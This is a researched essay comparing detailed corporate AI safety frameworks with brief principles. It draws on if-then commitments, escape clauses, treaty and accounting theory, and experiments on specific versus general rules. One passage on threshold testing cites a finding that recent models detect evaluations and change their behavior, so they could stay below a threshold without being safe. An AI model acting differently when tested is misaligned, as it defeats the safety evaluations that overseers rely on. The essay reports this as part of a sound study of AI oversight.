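# Do detailed corporate safety frameworks constrain behavior more than brief principles?

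## What the two kinds of promise are, and how to tell whether one binds

AI companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish promises about how they will keep their systems from causing serious harm. Some publish principles, which are short statements of values or prohibitions, usually a page or less, without procedures or thresholds. Many also publish a safety framework, a long document that sets out how the company will assess severe risks from its models (the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude), what triggers safeguards, and who decides. Both kinds of document consist of commitments, which are single statements in which a company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may".

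Most of these practices are voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found only a few jurisdictions starting to turn some of them into law. Much therefore depends on whether companies keep their promises when that is expensive, and on whether a longer document makes them more likely to do so.

### A page of principles and a safety framework

Google's AI principles of June 2018 are a good example of the short kind of promise. Google published them after thousands of its employees petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used the company's AI to analyze drone footage, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google (2018) promised socially beneficial applications, safety, privacy and accountability to people, and ruled out some uses, including weapons. The news report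 *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* quotes the ban.

Five years later, Anthropic (2023) issued the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is more than twenty pages long. Here is one clause from each document.

| | Google's principles, 2018 | Anthropic's framework, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The clause | Google will not build weapons, or anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | Anthropic will pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures |
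| When it applies | Always | When a model needs safeguards that are not ready |
| What settles a dispute | A judgment about what a project is mainly for | Test results, and a list of measures for each level of risk |

Frameworks have since become similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Nine have capability thresholds, and nine have conditions for halting release. A third of the twelve lack conditions for halting development, which is probably the most expensive thing a company could promise to do.

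### Thresholds, pauses and escape clauses

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. Anthropic arranged its thresholds into ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it scored 50 percent on a listed set of tasks that test whether a model could replicate itself and operate without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to improve its security enough that attackers other than states were unlikely to steal the weights. Before release, the model had to pass intensive testing by experts.

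This structure is called an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a set action if a model reaches a capability threshold. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (Karnofsky suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The developer of such a model may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

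It is hard to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. Ideally, testers would give novices the model and some equipment and see whether they made and released a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, or have human experts play the AI over chat to learn where novices get stuck. When Karnofsky wrote, they most often asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails the easy questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it would be one. A careful commitment therefore includes a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests suggest the threshold is near. A company that picks its own tests also has some influence over whether it ever has to keep its promise.

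Karnofsky argues for if-then commitments partly on political grounds. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can accept the same text, because the skeptics expect to pay for little beyond the tests. The commitments also give a company a schedule for building safeguards. But Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and looked to outside auditors and then regulation to take over. Karnofsky helped develop the idea with METR, is married to Anthropic's president, and through that marriage has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The doubts about voluntary promises go against those interests, so they are the more persuasive part of the paper.

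Many frameworks back their thresholds with a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready. How much this commits a company to depends on the wording. In the 2024 text that Karnofsky quotes, Google DeepMind would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it could keep the promise without stopping anything.

An escape clause goes further and lets a company relax a commitment under stated conditions. Karnofsky recommended one for early voluntary promises, which would let a company stop adhering if a rival that ignored such promises came close to building more capable models. The reasoning is that restraint would otherwise give the lead to the least careful developer. But close rivals are common in this industry, and the company itself would usually judge how close a rival is.

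The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the company's promise depend on its competitors. Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models as needed if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safety measures. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which is a much weaker commitment than its 2023 pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026.

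### From the White House to twelve frameworks

On July 21, 2023, seven companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It contained eight promises, each a sentence or two long, including security testing before release, protection of model weights, and tools to show users when content was AI-generated. Some called for outside oversight, but the text did not say who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account, as AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) notes. Anthropic's framework took effect that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by the time Karnofsky wrote.

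Governments then explicitly asked companies for frameworks. Sixteen organizations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced on May 21, 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep it below its threshold. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, two of which (Magic and NVIDIA) were not among the original sixteen.

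### Length is not specificity

A commitment is specific to the extent that it fixes who does what, by when, and what would count as failure. A single sentence can do this, and a long framework may not. The table gives one real promise for each combination of length and specificity.

| | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Short document | Develop and deploy AI "to help address society's greatest challenges" (White House, 2023) | Publish a safety framework by the summit in France (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) |
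| Long document | Apply "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a critical threshold (Amazon's framework, quoted by METR) | Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months (Anthropic, 2026) |

Many promises fall between the two kinds. Google's weapons ban names what it forbids, and a contract to build missiles would plainly breach it, but the headline on Kelleher's report called the pledge vague. The ban's phrase "principal purpose" leaves room to argue about whether it covers a system that finds targets for someone else's missile.

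Quantitative thresholds don't make a framework binding either. METR singles out xAI's framework for its heavy use of quantitative benchmarks, but xAI introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", which leaves unclear whether it has promised to use them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five leading companies with fuller frameworks than before, but finds that even after several rounds of updates these still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

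Comparing short documents with long ones will therefore mislead if it treats length as a stand-in for precision. It is better to compare individual commitments.

### Keeping a promise and being bound by it

Follow-through is whether a company did what it committed to do. A commitment *binds* when it makes a company do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done. A company can follow through on a commitment that doesn't bind it, because it can promise what it already does.

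Anthropic's 2023 framework contains both kinds of promise. Its ASL-2 measures applied to models Anthropic already had, and the company acknowledged that it had previously committed to many of them, so keeping those promises shows little beyond follow-through. Anthropic wrote that it expected the security and testing requirements for ASL-3 to be "difficult, binding constraints" that would take substantial effort and investment, so keeping those promises would be better evidence that the framework constrains its behavior.

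A commitment can also bind a company that doesn't keep it exactly. The same framework called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026), on the web page where it logs changes to the policy, lists a round that it finished three days late. In the policy's changelog, the company explains that the schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing. The late round was strictly a breach, but by the company's account, staff had rearranged their work around the deadline, which is evidence that the promise constrained them somewhat. Anthropic then doubled the interval to six months.

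When a company gives up something valuable, that also doesn't prove that a promise caused it to. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's current framework allows it to pause even when no clause requires it to. We could credit the framework with the pause only if we had some reason to think that Anthropic would have released the models without the framework.

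Researchers call a gap between an organization's formal policy and its actual practice "decoupling." The usual remedy is to have someone the company does not control check whether it followed the policy. Anthropic has now committed to commission, about once a year, a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Even a thorough review of this kind could show only whether the company did what it promised, not whether the promise changed its behavior, because no auditor can observe what the company would have done without it.

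### What can happen to a commitment

A commitment may be kept, kept late, missed, revised before it falls due, never triggered, or too vague to judge. The late evaluations are an example of *kept late*. An example of *kept* is a goal Anthropic set itself in February 2026, which was to have, by January 1, 2027, an in-house method for finding ways around its safeguards at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on October 6, 2026. Anthropic describes such goals as public targets and "not hard commitments", and it judged for itself whether it had met this one.

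Some companies missed the Seoul deadline. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as original signers with no published framework, and METR still hadn't added any of the four to its count by December 2025. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify because IBM summarized its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

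It can be hard to tell whether a company has revised a promise or broken it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and in March 2025 it withdrew that promise, with an explanation in the changelog. The promise had already fallen due if Anthropic had begun training such a model by then, but outsiders seldom know when training begins. Anthropic disclosed this change, whereas a silent revision is a material change to a commitment that the company's own account of the update does not identify. Readers can catch a silent revision only by comparing the old text with the new.

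The problem with untriggered promises is that the company usually decides whether the trigger has been met. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, so the duty attached to that threshold did not apply. Anthropic conceded that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Other promises, such as helping with society's greatest challenges, are too vague to judge because it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had broken them.

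### The counting problem

Anyone who turns these outcomes into a score has to decide what to count. Suppose Company A makes 10 vague promises, and nobody can prove that it broke any of them, while Company B makes 40 testable promises and keeps 32.

| Measure | Company A | Company B | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises provably broken | 0 | 8 | A |
| Share of promises that outsiders can test | 0 of 10 (0%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | B |
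| Promises demonstrably kept | 0 | 32 | B |
| Share of testable promises kept | 0 of 0 (undefined) | 32 of 40 (80%) | No comparison |

A newspaper that lists broken promises will make Company B look worse than Company A, which gives companies that fear such lists a reason to write like Company A. Counting kept promises reverses the ranking but rewards padding. If Company B added 60 easy promises about things it already did, its rate would rise from 32 of 40 (80 percent) to 92 of 100 with no change in its conduct. It could also delete the eight promises it broke and report 32 out of 32.

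Fixing the list of questions in advance is one way to limit the padding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies the same 65 criteria to twelve frameworks, so a company gains nothing by splitting one promise into five. These criteria assess only what companies wrote, so anyone scoring their conduct would still have to find out what they did.

Weighting the promises is harder. Seven of Company B's eight failures might be reports published a week late, and the eighth a refusal to pause. Counting them equally hides the only failure that matters. If 30 of the 32 promises it kept described existing practice, at most two of them bound it. Company A might have turned down a lucrative contract because of one of its vague sentences and still score zero for promises demonstrably kept.

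## Theoretical reasons why detail might bind, and why it might not

Lawyers, economists and treaty scholars have long argued about precise versus general wording. Little of their work concerns AI, but it helps explain how detail in a safety framework could change a company's conduct, and what other conditions that would require.

### What precise wording adds

Suppose a company wants to release a model before finishing the work to secure it. If it has promised only to develop AI responsibly, its executives can argue, perhaps sincerely, that releasing now is responsible because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. If it has promised to complete six listed security measures first, the same argument might persuade people that the promise was unwise, but not that the company kept it. A reporter who learns that two of the six measures are missing can report that the company broke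 its promise.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) argues that a precise treaty rule leaves less room for reasonable disagreement about what it requires. A general rule lets the parties interpret it in their own interest, especially where no court or agency can overrule them. Similarly, most AI companies interpret their own frameworks without a court or agency that can overrule them.

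Detail can also help employees raise concerns. An engineer who thinks a launch is premature will find it easier to point to a missing test than to debate the meaning of responsibility with a superior. Abbott and colleagues describe a similar effect among states. Once states accept a legal rule, they have to argue about its text, purpose and exceptions, and can no longer appeal only to their interests. A company policy carries less authority than a treaty, so the effect is probably weaker within companies.

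### How precision can backfire

A precise rule can constrain people less than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below normal. The vague instruction would slow them to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would not affect their speed. Precise drafting can also create exceptions and loopholes.

Precise terms may also lead a company to focus on the exact wording of a promise at the expense of its purpose, as Anthropic's three-month testing schedule did by the company's own account. Technical change makes this worse. A threshold defined by a test score depends on the quality of the test, and a test that was hard when the company chose it may soon be too easy to be informative. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating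 them and adjust their behavior, so a model could stay below a precise threshold without being safe. If the company keeps the old test, it follows a rule that no longer protects anyone, but if it replaces the test, it looks as if it is changing the standard to suit itself.

Thresholds create a further problem because the company usually runs the tests. If crossing a threshold automatically triggers a six-month delay, the company has a strong reason to choose tests that are less likely to show a crossing, or to interpret a borderline result as below the threshold. That reason is weaker if crossing the threshold triggers only a discussion. Making the consequence in an if-then commitment more precise and burdensome can therefore make the company's reports on whether the condition was met less trustworthy.

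### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what a law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, but they leave much of what a standard requires for a judge to decide afterward. In a safety framework, "do not release a model that scores above 20 percent on this test" is a rule, and "do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk" is a standard.

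Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to apply, because under a standard people must work out what it requires of them and a judge must later do so again. So rules take less work overall when the same situation comes up often. Suppose a company needs 100 days of expert work to write a precise threshold and 2 days to apply it to each model, while a general standard takes 10 days to write and 12 to apply. After nine models both have taken 118 days, and from the tenth model on the rule takes less work in total. But if new techniques force the company to rewrite the threshold after every five models, the rule takes 110 days per five models and the standard at most 70.

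On cost alone, this favors standards for the most advanced AI, where each company releases few models and the technology changes quickly. But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what it requires, which favors rules. A standard also relies on someone to decide afterward what it requires in a given case. If the only judge is the company that made the promise, that decision may never be made by anyone impartial.

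Kaplow separates this question of timing from a law's complexity. A one-line ban can be a rule, and a 20-page safety framework that lists factors to weigh can be a standard.

### Precision without obligation or an outside judge

Abbott and colleagues treat precision as one of three properties that make an arrangement more like law. The other two are obligation, which means that a rule legally binds the parties, and delegation, which means that the parties have given a third party the authority to interpret and apply it. Each property can vary independently. When Abbott and colleagues rank the eight combinations of high and low, they give obligation the most weight and precision the least.

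The paper's examples explain the ranking. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, has a vague ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade", but it is binding and courts have given it definite content over time, so the paper ranks such arrangements as virtually equal to the most legalized kind. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise, but its signatories explicitly made it non-binding and gave outsiders little authority over it, so a state that broke it faced no legal claim.

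Most safety frameworks are more like the Helsinki Final Act than the Sherman Act. Some of their clauses are precise, but companies adopt the frameworks voluntarily and interpret them themselves. Even the outside reviewers that Anthropic plans to commission will have no power to decide what its procedures require.

The ranking, however, does not measure behavior. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers can test whether legalization improves compliance. Even a non-binding text can matter if people are willing to take risks to invoke it. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc, for example, used the human rights provisions of the Helsinki Final Act to embarrass their governments.

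### A break-even calculation

In a simple model, a company breaks a promise when the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Detection means that outsiders discover what the company did and can show that it broke the promise. The penalty includes anything the company then loses, such as customers, staff or money paid in fines.

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by releasing a model now instead of waiting for the safeguards it promised. Suppose also that outsiders would have a 20 percent chance of showing that it broke its promise if the promise was vague, and an 80 percent chance if it was detailed.

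| Penalty if detected | Expected cost of breaking a vague promise | Expected cost of breaking a detailed promise |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $30 million, so the company breaks it | $120 million, so the company keeps it |
| $50 million | $10 million, so the company breaks it | $40 million, so the company breaks it |

Detail changes the outcome only in the first row. In the second row, no wording could make the promise bind, because even certain detection would cost the company just $50 million. Even in the first row, the company would break the detailed promise too if the value of an early release rose from $100 million to $130 million.

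Detail might raise the penalty somewhat, since a company with no excuse may face more anger, but only if someone reacts. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships by tonnage between the world wars. A weight limit is among the easiest promises to check on paper, yet a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics hampered its response to those it knew about or suspected.

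A company can also rewrite the promise before it falls due, an option the table leaves out. Suppose this costs $40 million in criticism. Under the larger penalty, a company with a detailed promise will rewrite it for $40 million rather than delay the release at a cost of $100 million or break the promise at an expected cost of $120 million. A company with a vague promise will still break it, because that costs only $30 million. Neither company delays the release, although the one with the detailed promise can truthfully report that it has never broken its word. The detailed promise binds only if rewriting it, like breaking it, costs more than $100 million. Silent revisions make rewriting cheaper, and a rule that outsiders must approve changes would make it more expensive.

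### Two recent models of visible compliance

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, build a fuller version of this calculation for AI. A vendor sells a system to a customer who requires a minimum level of auditability, meaning how easily others can check the system. The vendor chooses how auditable to make it and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor it. Extra auditability costs money and makes penalties more likely, so the vendor meets the minimum and stops. Its spending on actual safety depends on a different condition:

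*e* = (*F* / *k*) × (*H* + *Δ*)

Here *e* is how far the vendor reduces the probability of harm, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *k* measures how quickly further reductions become expensive. *H* is the vendor's exposure to penalties through evidence from its own openness and the customer's monitoring, and *Δ* is the additional exposure from independent audits. The formula holds until the vendor has eliminated the harm.

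In the paper's worked example, harm has a 60 percent probability if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces this to 37 percent when the customer can't easily switch vendors and nobody audits independently. Easier switching lowers it to 27 percent, because a customer who can leave has more reason to monitor. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero.

Visible requirements can still help in the model, because they produce some of the evidence in *H*. If the customer can't switch at all, doubling the required auditability in the example raises the vendor's reduction in harm from 18 to 33 percentage points. Halving the penalty as well lowers the reduction to about 16 points. With no penalty, the vendor does nothing for safety, however much outsiders can see.

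These numbers are illustrative, and the model covers one vendor at one moment, so it leaves out the reputation a company builds over years. Burnat and Davidson also warn that audits can become a ritual, in which case the audits add little to *Δ*.

Outsiders may also not know how large the penalty looks to a particular company. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies this problem with a borrower who offers a lender an interest rate and may later default, in which case a court gives the lender the borrower's assets. By Li's formula, a borrower known to have assets of 0.75 can credibly offer 50 percent interest and attracts a loan of 0.5, while one known to have 0.24 can credibly offer only 20 percent and attracts 0.2. If the lender can't tell them apart, both offer 20 percent and receive 0.2. The richer borrower can't prove its reliability with a more generous offer, because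 the poorer one would copy the offer and default.

By analogy, if a less committed rival can publish the same text, a company that would suffer badly from breaking its word may gain no trust by publishing a demanding framework, and so have less reason to write one. In Li's model, disclosure helps only if it rules out the worst case. An independent audit or a legal penalty might do that for an AI company. The analogy is loose, since the public doesn't lend to AI companies based on their frameworks. Li also notes that earlier models of repeated dealings reached the opposite conclusion about private information.

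### Why an exit should cost something

An escape clause can help a promise last, even though it seems to weaken it. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two countries that agree to keep tariffs low without knowing how much pressure their own industries will later put on them. A government under extreme pressure abandons the agreement if it has no escape clause. An escape clause lets the government raise a tariff temporarily, accept a public penalty, and return to the agreement with its reputation intact.

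The penalty for using an escape clause has to be high enough that governments don't use the clause constantly, which would leave the agreement achieving little, but low enough that they don't abandon the agreement as they would have without the clause. Under the postwar trade rules, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation.

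The break-even example works the same way if the company can't cheaply rewrite its promise. Suppose the detailed promise has an escape clause that costs $110 million to use. When an early release is worth $100 million, the company waits. If a rival's breakthrough raises that value to $300 million, the company pays the $110 million because it would expect to lose $120 million by breaking the promise. If the clause cost only $10 million, the company would use it in both cases. At $200 million, using the clause would cost more than the expected loss from breaking the promise.

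Clauses that release an AI company from its commitments when a rival is less careful usually carry no such penalty, so this theory predicts that companies will use them often. The theory may not fully apply to AI companies, though. Trading partners tolerate each other's exits partly because each may need one later, and the public has no similar reason to forgive a company.

### Promising what one would do anyway

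So far we have treated the promise as fixed, but companies choose what to promise. Downs and colleagues were responding to researchers who had found that states generally comply with treaties despite weak enforcement. Those researchers blamed most violations on ambiguous texts, limited capacity and changing circumstances, and some concluded that punishment hardly mattered. If they were right, clearer wording would remove a major cause of broken promises.

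Downs and colleagues reply that states can choose treaties they will find easy to keep. They compare this to a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts. She finds that orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

They measure an agreement's difficulty by its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate why depth matters with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. To deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, each must threaten a tariff war of two periods. Even the threat of a permanent tariff war can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

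The historical record partly supports their theory. The interim agreement from the first US-Soviet arms limitation talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Most reductions in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, deeper commitments came with stronger enforcement. But a later US-Soviet treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent without provisions for punishment. Their explanation is that the Soviet collapse had changed what both sides would have done without a treaty. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to refute when nobody can observe what would have happened without one.

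For AI companies, the theory implies that detail could make them more likely to keep their promises but also lead them to promise less. A company that expects outsiders to check a precise promise has a reason to promise no more than it already does, and it can state its ambitions vaguely. Comparing compliance rates would then make detail look effective even if it hadn't changed what companies do.

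### Policies that don't reach the work

The break-even model assumes that someone at the company weighs the costs and decides whether to keep the promise. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how policies can go unfollowed without such a decision. They argue that organizations often adopt policies, offices and procedures because society regards them as proper, and that having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. Following them closely can interfere with daily work, so organizations let what they do differ from what their policies say. They also avoid close inspection, which might expose the gap, and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

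This is decoupling, and it can happen without bad intentions. A safety team may write a careful framework while a product team plans its launches on a different schedule. More detail wouldn't necessarily close the gap, since a long framework is itself a sign that a company takes safety seriously, whether or not the company follows it. The organization theorist Nils Brunsson took the idea further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), arguing that talk can compensate for action when an organization under conflicting demands satisfies one group with what it says and another with what it does.

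The similarity that METR found among the twelve published frameworks is weak evidence of decoupling between the frameworks and practice. One would expect similar texts if companies adopted them for legitimacy, but also if companies copied features that work or wrote what governments asked for at Seoul. Comparing the texts with what staff do would be a much better test.

### What each theory predicts

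The theories disagree about what should happen when a promise becomes expensive.

| Theory | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Detail binds by exposing breaches | Companies keep specific promises more often than vague ones that cost as much to keep | Companies abandon both equally often |
| Rules and standards (Kaplow) | Precise thresholds need frequent rewriting where the technology changes quickly | Precise thresholds stay useful over several generations of models |
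| Obligation and delegation (from Abbott and colleagues' ranking) | Vague promises with an outside judge constrain companies more than precise ones without | Precise voluntary promises change expensive decisions with no outside judge |
| Break-even model with rewriting | Companies revise detailed promises shortly before they become costly | Companies leave such promises alone and keep them, although revising them would be cheap |
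| Visible compliance (Burnat and Davidson) | Companies meet the visible minimum and stop, and independent access increases their safety work | Independent access makes no difference to safety work |
| Costly exits (Rosendorff and Milner) | Companies often use free escape clauses, and return to their promises after using costly ones | Companies under pressure leave free escape clauses unused |
| Selection (Downs and colleagues) | Follow-through is high on cheap promises and falls as they get more expensive, unless penalties rise too | Companies keep expensive promises without facing penalties |
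| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | Frameworks grow more alike while practices differ, and companies avoid inspection | Inspectors find that practice matches the text |

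## Controlled experiments on specific and general rules

Companies choose how to word their promises, so a company that writes precise ones might have behaved well anyway. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the wording at random. Their results seem to conflict. Specific rules made people behave better in ethical dilemmas, but precise accounting standards made finance executives report more aggressively.

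### Specific rules leave less room for excuses

Mulder, Jordan and Rink (2015), in *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions*, ran five studies and found that specific rules promoted ethical decisions more strongly than general ones. They attribute this to moral rationalization, in which people give themselves reasons to think a wrong act is acceptable. People rationalized less under a specific rule. Mulder and colleagues ruled out two other explanations, fear of punishment and failure to see how a general rule applied to the decision. Apparently people understood the general rule but justified breaking it.

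However, specific rules had no effect on decisions they did not explicitly cover, whereas general rules had a weaker effect that depended less on the kind of behavior. Combining the two didn't help either, perhaps because people read the general rule in light of the specific one. If so, a company can't count on a broad principle at the start of a safety framework to cover whatever its detailed procedures leave out.

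A master's thesis by van Hoesel (2017), *The Effect of Specific Rules on Leaders' Disciplining Behavior Towards Ethical Transgressions*, tested whether specific rules also make managers stricter. The 208 respondents, 43 percent of whom held leadership positions, imagined running an insurance department where an employee had made the company a profit by selling a customer two overlapping policies. Some respondents read that the company's code required staff to sell insurance responsibly, some that it banned selling overlapping policies, and some that it had no rule on the matter. They then chose a response on a nine-point scale from a reward to dismissal.

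The average response was 7.09 under the specific rule, 6.64 under the general rule and 6.31 with no rule. The difference between the specific rule and no rule was statistically significant, at about half a standard deviation. The difference between the specific and general rules was only about a third of a standard deviation, so the evidence for it is weaker. The test was also an easy one for the specific rule, which named the exact offense.

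Van Hoesel told some respondents that the market was highly competitive and others that it was stable. The rules worked about equally well in both groups. But competition by itself didn't change how respondents treated the employee, so the scenario doesn't seem to have created commercial pressure, and the experiment can't show whether a specific rule still works under it.

### A code of ethics compared with one sentence

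McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, came closer to comparing a brief principle with a longer document. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. This second group saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, most adapted from developers' questions on an online forum.

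The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. Some of the dilemmas were probably too easy to reveal an effect. When the choice was between taking source code home on a personal drive and staying late at work, 27 of 29 students with the code of ethics chose to stay, as did 32 of 34 without it.

The study was also too small to rule out moderate effects. In another dilemma about intellectual property, 35 of 49 professionals with the code chose one option, compared with 28 of 56 without it. This gap of 21 percentage points was not statistically significant after McNamara and colleagues corrected for testing many dilemmas. They also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do at work.

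The students' answers were more clearly related to their knowledge of a real scandal. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test, and 19 students mentioned the case. None of them would write similar software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed their minds.

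The ACM code consists mostly of general principles, so the result is consistent with the weak effect that Mulder and colleagues found for general rules. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics, and others that found no significant effect.

### Precise standards and finance executives

The accounting experiments mostly concern leases. A company that rents a machine for nearly all of its useful life has in effect bought it on credit. Accountants call this a capital lease, and the company must record the machine as an asset and the payments as debt. Executives often prefer to call it an operating lease, or ordinary rental, which can make the company's finances look better. A precise standard might define a capital lease as one that lasts more than 75 percent of the machine's useful life, while a less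 precise one might say "for the major part" of it.

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments in which chief financial officers classified a lease. Those given the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively. They also agreed with one another more, although critics of less precise standards expect such standards to produce inconsistent accounts.

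The likely reason is that executives can easily defend a decision that stays on the right side of a 75 percent line, but have to worry that a regulator will read a phrase like "the major part" differently than they do. Hunter, Rose and colleagues write in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* that the debriefing of the officers in the earlier study supports this explanation.

Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees its financial reporting. Executives were less likely to report aggressively when the committee was strong under the precise standard, but the committee's strength had no effect under the less precise one.

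Hunter and colleagues describe two other experiments with similar results. In one, Psaros and Trotman (2004) asked participants whether a company had to include another firm in its accounts, and marginally more left it out under precise rules. In the other, Peytcheva (2018) showed participants a picture that could be a duck or a rabbit and gave them a financial incentive to say rabbit. When the picture was fairly clear, precise and general guidelines worked equally well. When it was more ambiguous, fewer people said rabbit under general guidelines.

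These participants classified cases that the experimenters had written. Real companies can also redesign a transaction so that the rule classifies it the way they prefer. Hunter and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas, which found that companies that had relied heavily on capital leases moved toward operating leases after a US standard forced companies to put capital leases on their balance sheets.

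### Why the results differ

Incentives explain part of the difference. Hunter and colleagues gave a lease case to 135 experienced preparers of financial statements, more than half of them chief financial officers, and varied both the standard and the participants' pay. When participants could sell their company stock at any time, the precise standard led to more aggressive reporting than the general one, as in the earlier experiments. When they had to hold the stock for five years, the precise standard led to less aggressive reporting. Hunter and colleagues had predicted this because they expected long-term pay to shift executives' attention from regulators to the company's future, which would make a general standard less effective at making them cautious.

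Expertise probably explains less, because Peytcheva's task required no accounting knowledge and still produced results similar to those of the lease experiments. Expertise may still matter for redesigning transactions, which none of these experiments tested.

The prospect of review is a more plausible explanation. The finance executives worried about justifying themselves to regulators, whereas fear of punishment did not explain Mulder and colleagues' results. A vague rule may work well when someone else will judge how people applied it, but poorly when they judge for themselves. If that were the full explanation, though, a strong audit committee should also have made executives more careful under the vague standard. Perhaps concern about regulators had already made them so cautious that the committee had little further effect.

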